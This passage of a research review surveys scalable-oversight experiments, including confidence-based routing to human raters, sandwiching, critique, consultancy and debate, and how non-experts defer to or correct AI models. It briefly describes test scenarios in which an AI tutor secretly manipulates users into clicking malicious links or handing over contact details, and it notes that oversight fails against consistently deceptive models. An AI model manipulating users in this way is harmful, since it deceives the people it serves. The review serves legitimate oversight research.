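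People who are less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve the result, as long as the AI's confidence can be used to identify the questions on which they are more accurate. The improvement is small because most questions are not sent to them. It may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result. When they later sent the 280 sentences to raters who saw evidence from the AI, accuracy reached 91.3%, but those raters had also had more opportunity to practise.

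### Evidence without a verdict

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI's work to show raters. They divided the pool into ten groups averaging 72 active raters, each of whom judged about 36 sentences. One group had no assistance, and the other nine each saw a different display. They used the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, and the main results cover the same 280 sentences as before.

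The displays were built from several elements. Search results listed the AI's queries and the pages it had found. Evidence gave word-for-word quotations that the AI had selected as most relevant, with links. Other displays added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. All of them carried a warning to raters that the information could be misleading.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
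|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the AI was right, but lost so much when it was wrong that their overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence display helped less when the AI was right, but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. It was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy.

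Raters shown a quotation must decide for themselves whether it supports the sentence, so they can reach the right answer even when the AI did not. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was good. Some wrong verdicts may have come with good evidence. Showing quotations may look safe partly for this reason, and it might be less safe with an assistant that found misleading ones.

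The result for the evidence display is promising but not conclusive. The comparison with unaided raters gave a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. Raters who saw search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, hardly better than with no assistance, and took longer per sentence than with any other display.

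If the percentages in the table stayed the same as the AI improved, showing raters the verdict would be the best choice only while the AI was right between about 74% and 76% of the time. Below that range, raters who saw only the evidence would be more accurate than those who saw the verdict. Above it, as on easier sentences than these, the AI alone would be more accurate than raters with either display.

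### Two sides of an argument

One of the nine displays was a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides. Raters saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters and significantly less often than those who saw evidence.

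The debate display neither misled raters when the AI's usual verdict was wrong nor helped them when it was right. It may have prevented over-reliance only because raters ignored it. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so the result is a poor test of what better debaters could do.

### The practised raters

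By the third wave, many raters had practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams at the company. Jain and colleagues again had raters judge all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 people in each of four conditions. Individual unaided raters were right on 82.7% of the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

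The evidence display no longer made a significant difference. A smaller benefit was to be expected, because the raters now made fewer mistakes. In the second wave, evidence cut the share of wrong answers from 32.7% to 26.7%, a reduction of about 18%. An 18% reduction in the practised raters' errors would have added almost 5 points to their accuracy. But routed accuracy with individual verdicts rose only from 89.7% to 89.9%, which implies a gain of one or two points on the difficult sentences.

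Practised raters may have learned to find the same evidence themselves. Some had also used the assistant in the second wave and may have learned from it where to look. Similarly, the customer support agents kept some of their improvement when their software went down. But the estimates are uncertain, so the benefit may have shrunk less than it seems or been smaller than six points to begin with.

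The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced the raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the gain model introduced earlier, people lose about this much accuracy if they switch to the AI's verdict in 30% of disagreements, whether or not it is right. The practised raters were nearly 14 points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so such switching lowered their accuracy more than it would have before they practised. The same display without the confidence score had no significant effect.

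Practice also accounts for about half of the two-point improvement that Jain and colleagues found with routing and evidence. They compared the 91.3% from the assisted run with the 89.3% from unaided raters in the first wave, but anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the assisted run. In the third wave, routing reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no assistance and 90.5% with those who saw evidence. The assisted run also collected more verdicts per sentence than the third wave, which makes a majority vote more reliable.

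### Did individual raters improve?

The pool's average could have risen without anyone learning anything, if less accurate raters lost interest and more accurate ones kept returning. Jain and colleagues do not report how many raters returned from one wave to the next, or each rater's accuracy in each wave. Memory of particular sentences can explain little of the rise, because a rater who judged 36 of the 611 sentences in the second wave had seen only about 6% of the difficult ones.

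Both explanations would mean that assistance helped a less accurate group more than a more accurate one, but neither shows who benefited within a group. The six-point rise in the second wave's average could have come from the best raters using the evidence to find the decisive fact, even if the weakest misread it. Each rater in that wave saw only one display, so nobody has both an aided and an unaided score to compare.

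One experiment changed how hard people tried by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters offered the bonus, those without assistance were right on 68.9% of the difficult sentences, and a separate group given evidence was right on 72.4%. That is a gain of 3.5 points, compared with 6.0 among raters who were not offered a bonus. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may be less useful to higher-quality raters, but the difference between the two gains is smaller than its standard error.

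The bonus encouraged effort, which helped raters check sentences on their own but did not make them much better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, raters without assistance were right 67.1% of the time with a bonus and 61.4% without one. But when raters with a bonus saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy on those sentences still fell significantly.

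A direct test would measure each rater's unaided accuracy on one set of sentences, then randomly assign raters to work with or without assistance on another set. The sessions would have to be long, because accuracy measured on few sentences is noisy. If a rater is right 75% of the time and judges 28 sentences, the most that the third-wave analysis counted per rater, the standard error of their score is about 8 percentage points. With scores this noisy, researchers would also have to guard against regression to the mean.

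### Harder and more varied questions

This kind of assistance suits single sentences, because one good quotation can settle whether a sentence is accurate. Jain also directed a follow-up with a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, comprehension of long texts and the ability to notice when an AI assistant was being deceptive. They compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with 420 raters from Prolific.

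Xu and colleagues set aside one group of fact-finding questions, on which the AI scored 98%, and used part of the rest to set the routing rules. On the remaining 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. They estimate that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an improvement this small, so it cannot show whether routing helped.

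People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so sending each question to whichever would answer it correctly could have raised accuracy nearly nine points above the AI's alone. But the AI's confidence did not show which questions people should answer, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because an AI that is confidently wrong about deception will not refer the case to a person.

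In one set of deception questions, an AI tutor secretly tried to make its user do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. Human raters noticed some manipulation that the AI rater missed, such as the tutor steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address. The AI rater was better at spotting technical threats. Raters who are weaker overall can therefore be better at one kind of case, and a system that assigned cases by type of threat might use them better than one that relies on confidence.

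Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. They showed 46 raters the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions, individual raters were right 38.3% of the time with this assistance and 28.4% without it. The AI's first choice alone was right on 37.7% of the questions.

| | Unaided raters | Raters shown two AI answers | Gain |
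|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

Most of the benefit came when the AI's main answer was right, and only that gain was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the main answer was wrong. In those cases, however, they did no worse on average than unaided raters, so this is not over-reliance in the stricter sense used so far. One reason may be that the second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was wrong. The gain was about 12 points larger when the main answer was right, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the difference is itself uncertain.

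The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers took a majority vote among three raters. Unaided raters reached 35.2% by voting and assisted raters 38.5%. Voting added almost 7 points to the unaided raters' individual accuracy but almost nothing to the assisted raters'. Voting cancels out mistakes that raters do not share, and raters who have all read the same two suggestions are likely to make the same mistakes. In the Google DeepMind run that gave raters evidence but no verdict, voting raised accuracy on the difficult sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%, though with more raters per sentence. An organisation that uses panels of overseers may therefore gain less from showing them answers than tests on individuals suggest.

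Another form of assistance divided each question into smaller ones. The AI answered those it had high confidence in, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers. This worked well for some questions that required several facts, but overall the majority answer was right on 29.5% of the difficult questions, compared with 35.2% for unaided raters.

The answers to all 17 deception questions in this test were wrong, although unaided raters had got nine of the questions right. In one case, a tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, but never asked people whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which they might have answered correctly.

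Xu and colleagues recruited only non-specialists and did not analyse the results by skill, so their findings do not show which raters gained most. They expect that specialists might produce different results on questions about advanced science, where unaided raters knew too little to correct the AI.

### Whether the person or the AI was better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers a broader comparison, covering experiments in which people were sometimes better than the AI and sometimes worse. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

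The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison between experiments that score performance differently. On average, a person with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than a person alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. These averages combine two kinds of experiment that had very different results.

| Better performer alone | Combination compared with the better performer | Combination compared with the person alone |
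|---|---|---|
| Person | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 | +0.74 |

When the person was better alone than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, the person improved but did not reach the AI's level. People gained more over their own unaided performance when they were the weaker partner (0.74, compared with 0.46 when they were the stronger). That gain is the relevant measure of whether assistance helps weaker people, so the first result does not show that assistance favours strong people, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that.

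Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. The gain was 14 points where people were weaker and 9 where they were stronger, but people with AI beat the AI alone only on the bird task.

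The gains on hotel reviews and bird identification require different abilities. In the gain model, people could get the whole improvement on hotel reviews by switching to the AI's answer in 78% of disagreements, without judging which answer was right. On birds, switching indiscriminately would have made them less accurate, because the AI was worse at the task than they were. To gain 9 points, they had to recognise many of its good suggestions and reject most of its bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

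This comparison is across tasks and experiments, not between weak and strong people doing the same work. Regression to the mean may also exaggerate the difference, because the same unaided scores are used both to decide which partner is better and as the baseline for measuring the gain. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies showing an improvement over people alone were more likely to be published.

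Results with newer systems follow the same general pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. People again gained more when the AI was better than they were at the task.

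However, crowdworkers gained less than other participants, whereas we would expect them to gain more if assistance always helped non-specialists most. Researchers may have given crowdworkers different tasks from doctors or programmers, which could explain the result. *AutoAnalysis* also did not correct its exploratory comparisons for the number of characteristics it examined. Recruitment source is a poor measure of skill too, because a crowdworker may be excellent at checking everyday facts and a specialist may be a novice outside their own field.

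## Non-experts questioning a model about subjects they do not know

Someone who asks a chatbot about contract law, with nothing else to consult, has to judge each answer by the chatbot's other answers, whereas a fact-checker with web access can look for a quotation that settles the matter. In experiments where people can consult only the model, those who know little about the subject become much more accurate, but largely by adopting what the model tells them. Those who already know some of the answers gain less but are the most likely to correct the model.

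### The sandwiching design

Sandwiching, the design of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, tests oversight on subjects that experts already understand, so researchers can check the overseers' answers. The overseers are non-experts who may consult the model but not the experts. If a method brings them close to expert accuracy, it might also work on future questions that no expert can answer.

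Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified test at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced live experts.

The participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to search with the model's help. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

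| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People chatting with an unreliable model did better than either they or the model did alone. They reported that they trusted it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it separately whether each possible answer was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, to see whether it contradicted itself. For questions about stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

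The table leaves out the best unaided participant in each group. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, each higher than the remaining participants' average with the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. Without these two, the experiment also cannot show whether strong participants gain less than weak ones.

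Two other features limit what the result shows about oversight. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, although their accuracy barely rose from the first half of the work to the second. They also became overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

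People can beat both themselves and the model without ever evaluating an argument. They need only answer the questions they know and take the model's word on the others. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers, recognises which ones they know, and defers on the rest to a model with accuracy *a*. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the questions, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*, and margin over the model = *k*(1 − *a*).

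Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a 75% accurate model on the rest scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%, which is 7.5 points above the model. With a 95% accurate model, the score rises to 96.5%, but the margin falls to 1.5 points. The table adds two other people, for yes-or-no questions where a person working alone guesses the answers they do not know.

| Share of answers known | Alone | With a 75% accurate model (margin over it) | With a 95% accurate model (margin over it) |
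|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% (0) | 95% (0) |
| 30% | 65% | 82.5% (+7.5) | 96.5% (+1.5) |
| 60% | 80% | 90% (+15) | 98% (+3) |

With the weaker model, the person who knows nothing gains the most, 25 points, but adds nothing to what the model could do alone. The person who knows 60% of the answers gains only 10 points but corrects 15 of the 25 mistakes the model makes in every 100 questions. Assistance narrows the gap between them because each defers to the model only on the questions they can't answer. A study that measures only gain would rank the first person higher, while one that measures how many of the model's errors each person catches would rank the second higher.

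The margin is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. The estimate *k*(1 − *a*) assumes that the model's errors are spread evenly. The margin is probably smaller, because models tend to fail on obscure questions, which non-experts seldom know either. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the margin is zero, even if the model makes many mistakes on other questions.

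On the four-option exam, a person who guesses blindly gets a quarter of the unknown questions right, so an unaided score of 57.2% implies knowing about 43% of the answers. Deferring on the rest to a model that is also right 57.2% of the time would give about 76%, close to the participants' actual 75.4%. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, compared with an actual 76.8%. Using the model's accuracy with the best prompting raises the predictions to 80% for the exam and 77% for the stories. Deferring in this way could therefore account for most or all of the improvement, but the arithmetic doesn't show that anyone used this strategy.

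### What the transcripts show

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' study and from a replication that used a stronger model. In the original study, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. It was lower when they cleared the conversation to start again, which was meant to help them catch the model's mistakes.

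Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model, and that this probably contributed to the gain. The pattern fits that explanation, but question difficulty could also produce it. People ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, even if each extra message helps. A better test would compare short and long conversations about the same question, ideally with the length assigned at random.

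The story questions showed no such pattern, as participants sent 4.5 messages on average whether they ended up right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have helped little there, because nobody had time to read the whole story and learn the answer independently. But participants could check the model's quotations against the text. These quotations resemble the web quotations that helped Google DeepMind's raters, and the story result is better evidence of checking than the exam result.

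### Questions chosen to be unfamiliar

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give full details of two new experiments in *Confirmation bias*, an extended version of the same paper. They picked subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Every question had two possible answers, and the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

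In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, one per subject, with help from GPT-3.5. They first answered on their own, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. They could not use the web. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but this was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's first answer.

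Half of the participants also read the model's argument for each of the two answers before chatting with it. This made them less inclined to adopt the model's preferred answer, and they were significantly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Overall they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half. The difference was not significant, but each participant answered so few questions that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of four points. Participants who read the arguments assigned somewhat less accurate probabilities to their answers than the other half did.

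Each participant faced one question on which the model's first answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time, so a participant could succeed by believing it. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. The other 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or luck. About one in five of the 192 participants therefore overcame the model's error by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

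### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave people far more time and an independent source. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers and paid them $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and estimated the probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final verdict. A randomly chosen half also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

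The guiding questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Specialists judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the study tested mediocre guidance. In the first of two recruitment waves, people with the guidance did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each right answer and relaxed the rules on how long to search.

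After doing independent research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than they had been after first reading it, even on questions where the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But it still raised their average confidence in the wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer needs to catch.

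Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' notes support this interpretation. Several treated finding nothing against the model's answer as evidence for it. One who had struggled to understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

That reasoning has some merit when the model is usually right. Finding no contradiction makes an answer somewhat more likely to be right, provided that the search had a fair chance of finding one if the answer was wrong. Non-experts may overestimate that chance because they do not know what a contradiction in surgery or evidence law would look like. The sources they found may also have been misleading in themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare confidence in the same wrong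 answers between people who saw those answers before searching and people who did not.

Ten more people answered the questions using only web search. They averaged 73%, so seeing GPT-4's answer seems to have added little to what a person could find online. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only the model's answer and 6 for those who also had guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of the assisted participants.

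Deference to the model would produce this narrowing of scores. Everyone answered the same 48 questions, so anyone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%, and the assisted scores cluster around that figure. If people did defer, the model's answers raised the lowest scores and lowered the highest without changing the average. The ten were not part of the randomised experiment and may have differed from the others in ability or effort, so this comparison is only suggestive.

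### Results by knowledge and reasoning skill

Recchia and colleagues also recorded participants' skills and backgrounds, but these results give little evidence about who gained. In the first experiment, people with better numeracy were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.25), as were people better at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises (0.15). Scores on a set of trick questions and on a difficult logic puzzle did not predict accuracy. Numeracy no longer predicted accuracy once the analysis accounted for other factors, and it did not predict how far people moved towards the model's answer.

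These are correlations with accuracy, not with the gain from assistance. Each participant also answered only four questions, so their score is a very rough measure of ability, and only a strong relationship would be detectable.

In the second experiment, neither professional experience in medicine or law nor having learned an invented language made a detectable difference. But the analysis covered all 48 questions, and a doctor's training would help mainly with the 12 on surgery. Among all participants, including the ten who had no AI, only 16 had experience in medicine, ten in law and three with an invented language. A proper test would compare doctors with lawyers on surgical and legal questions, so that each group was expert on only one set.

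### Evidence that conversation adds something

A much larger dataset suggests that deference is not the whole explanation. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, asked people from Prolific to answer MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 of these people to 396 questions. Their statistical model separately estimates each person's ability alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty.

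In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points, and chatting with Llama raised it by 16. Always adopting Llama's answers would have made people less accurate. If people answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest, they would gain about 27 points with GPT-4o, enough to explain the whole improvement, but only about 8 with Llama. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone.

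The least able people gained most, and the AI narrowed the gap in ability by about 59%. Less able people who started with the right answer were no more likely to abandon it than more able people were. In the gain model, this means *s* does not rise with skill, which favours the weaker person. Skill at working with the AI was also partly separate from skill at the questions. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew gained more from it, though they did no better without it.

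The benefit seems to depend on being able to ask questions. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received fixed AI advice with an explanation. People given advice did better than those working alone where the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong.

Whether people outperform the model depends on how researchers test the model by itself. Chang and colleagues found that tests allowing only a one-letter answer were poor predictors of how well people did with the model, and that tests letting it write out its reasoning were better ones. In the tests with written reasoning, GPT-4o alone did better on the mathematics questions than people who were using it. A model may also solve a question in conversation that it fails in a test, as GPT-3.5 did in 20 of the conversations that Recchia and colleagues read.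 Some of people's apparent success on questions the AI "could not solve" may therefore come from deferring to correct answers it gave in conversation.

### Could better methods do more?

Defenders of sandwiching can reply that these experiments tested only the simplest methods. Bowman and colleagues described plain chat as a trivial baseline, useful mainly for showing that such experiments were possible. Recchia and colleagues say that little can be concluded from their results about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that confirmation bias may be weaker with stronger methods or expert judges. If chat or mediocre research questions fail, that is not evidence against other methods, such as a full debate between models.

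A newer sandwiching study, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), supports this reply on a different kind of task. Non-experts directed a model as it wrote the requirements for a website. The system breaks the job into small decisions and asks users to choose between options or rank them, though they can also say that they do not know or do not care. It carries each choice forward into later questions. Zhou and colleagues measured how many of the user's intended requirements appeared in the final document.

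The share rose from 50% under ordinary chat to 67% with the structured questions for GPT-5, from 36% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini and Claude, ordinary chat did worse than a coding tool that asked the user no questions, which suggests that chat can be a weak baseline. Most of the evidence comes from 37 test cases in which one AI played the user and another scored the document, although Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller checks with people.

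The website task also gives non-experts an advantage they lack when asking about surgery, because they know what they want and the model can find out only by asking. This remains true however capable the model becomes, so the margin in the deference formula need not shrink to zero. Better questions can draw out what users already know, but they cannot provide the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake about surgery. A method for such subjects has to make errors visible to someone who does not know the subject.

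## Critiques and debates for weak judges

A person who cannot find the mistake in an answer may still recognise it once someone points it out. Critiques and debates between AI models rely on this. They have helped people most clearly when the models could quote something the person had not read. Experiments that compare judges of different ability mostly use AI models as the judges. In these experiments, a single critique can greatly improve a judge's verdicts, but some of the least capable judges do not check the critique and gain nothing from it.

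### How the methods work

In critique, one model answers a question and a second model, or another copy of the first, lists the flaws in the answer. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads both and decides whether to accept the answer. The critic searches the whole answer for mistakes, so the judge only has to check the ones the critic lists.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer. The judge questions it for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has the same structure, because a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline. In the usual version, they assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend,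 so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the model.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Each makes an opening argument, then they respond to each other for a set number of rounds. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. They hoped that honesty would be each debater's best strategy, because the opponent could expose a lie. A debate can also narrow a large question to one disputed point, so that the judge needs only enough ability to settle that point.

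### Early results with people

In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looking for flaws in summaries found more with a model's critiques than without them, in about the same time. Most of the flaws they reported with assistance drew on the critiques, and there were about as many of these as all the flaws people found without assistance. People edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They may have checked the rest, but the number of flaws reported is a poor measure of checking. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, although people also found more of the serious ones.

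OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to critique computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then compared critiques of it. They recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. Invented bugs are a particular danger for a weak overseer, because someone who cannot read code cannot check the line and dismiss a false objection as a programmer can.

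*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest early result for debate with human judges. The study used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test Bowman and colleagues also used. Only the debaters could read each story. A tool marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judges knew to trust only those. Each question had two possible answers, and each debate lasted three rounds.

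| Judges who had not read the story | No assistance | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges. Consultancy helped the more accurate judges more, raising accuracy by 18 points for people but only 6 for models. Model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

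These judges were non-experts only because they had not read the story. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with other judges and explained their decisions best, which probably removed some of the weakest. The result therefore shows that debate can give capable people facts they lack, but provides little evidence about whether it helps people who struggle to weigh an argument.

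### Judges with different beliefs

People may also judge badly because they already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared Americans who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 with sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each participant judged whether a claim was true, read three rounds of arguments from GPT-4o, and judged it again. They could not look up the sources GPT-4o cited.

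| Prior belief | Before debate | After debate | Gain | Debate's advantage over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 points | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 points | 4.7 points |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics equally. The claim in the study's summary that debate helped mainstream judges most refers to its advantage over consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for a random side. Judging by the study's figures, about 56% of mainstream judges' verdicts were right after consultancy, compared with about 64% of sceptics', so consultancy seems to have served mainstream judges worse. This difference between the groups is uncertain, since the test for it gave a p-value of 0.13, and debate's advantage among sceptics was not significant by itself.

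Another weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges were more practised and probably better. After the consultancies, the researchers chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The seven-point gains do not depend on this comparison, because they compare the same people's judgements before and after the debate.

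The two groups differed in prior belief but were almost equally accurate before the debate. Neither was clearly weaker, so their equal gains cannot show whether debate narrows a gap in ability. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* extends the experiment with people to claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects. Its summary gives separate figures for the belief groups only for COVID-19.

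### Missing information and missing ability

Debate could help a judge by supplying information or by making a difficult argument easier to assess. To separate these benefits, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with four AI models as judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge and debaters saw the same material, so they could differ only in ability.

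When the judge couldn't read the article, debate made it more accurate than answering alone. But a judge that could read the article did at least as well without debate. On the other tasks, debate gave judges that were weaker than the debaters, "but not too weak", little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate therefore helped mainly by giving the judge information it lacked. This fits the result for Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves and gained nothing from reading two opposing arguments.

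Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the consultant was wrong half the time. The open versions, in which a model chooses its own side, are more informative. In open consultancy, judges were just as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, which is the indiscriminate switching described earlier. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. An opponent seems to protect judges against bad advice while making them slightly less likely to accept good advice.

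### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found much larger benefits on tasks where the judge could see everything. They asked whether a weak model could label a stronger model's answers accurately enough for use in training. The stronger model, the proposer, wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, then decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. The weaker judge read the exchange and marked the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

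This design removed two features that had made debate look more effective than it was. The critic could not win by revealing a hidden text, and nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The programs came from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with automatic tests. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid changes into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

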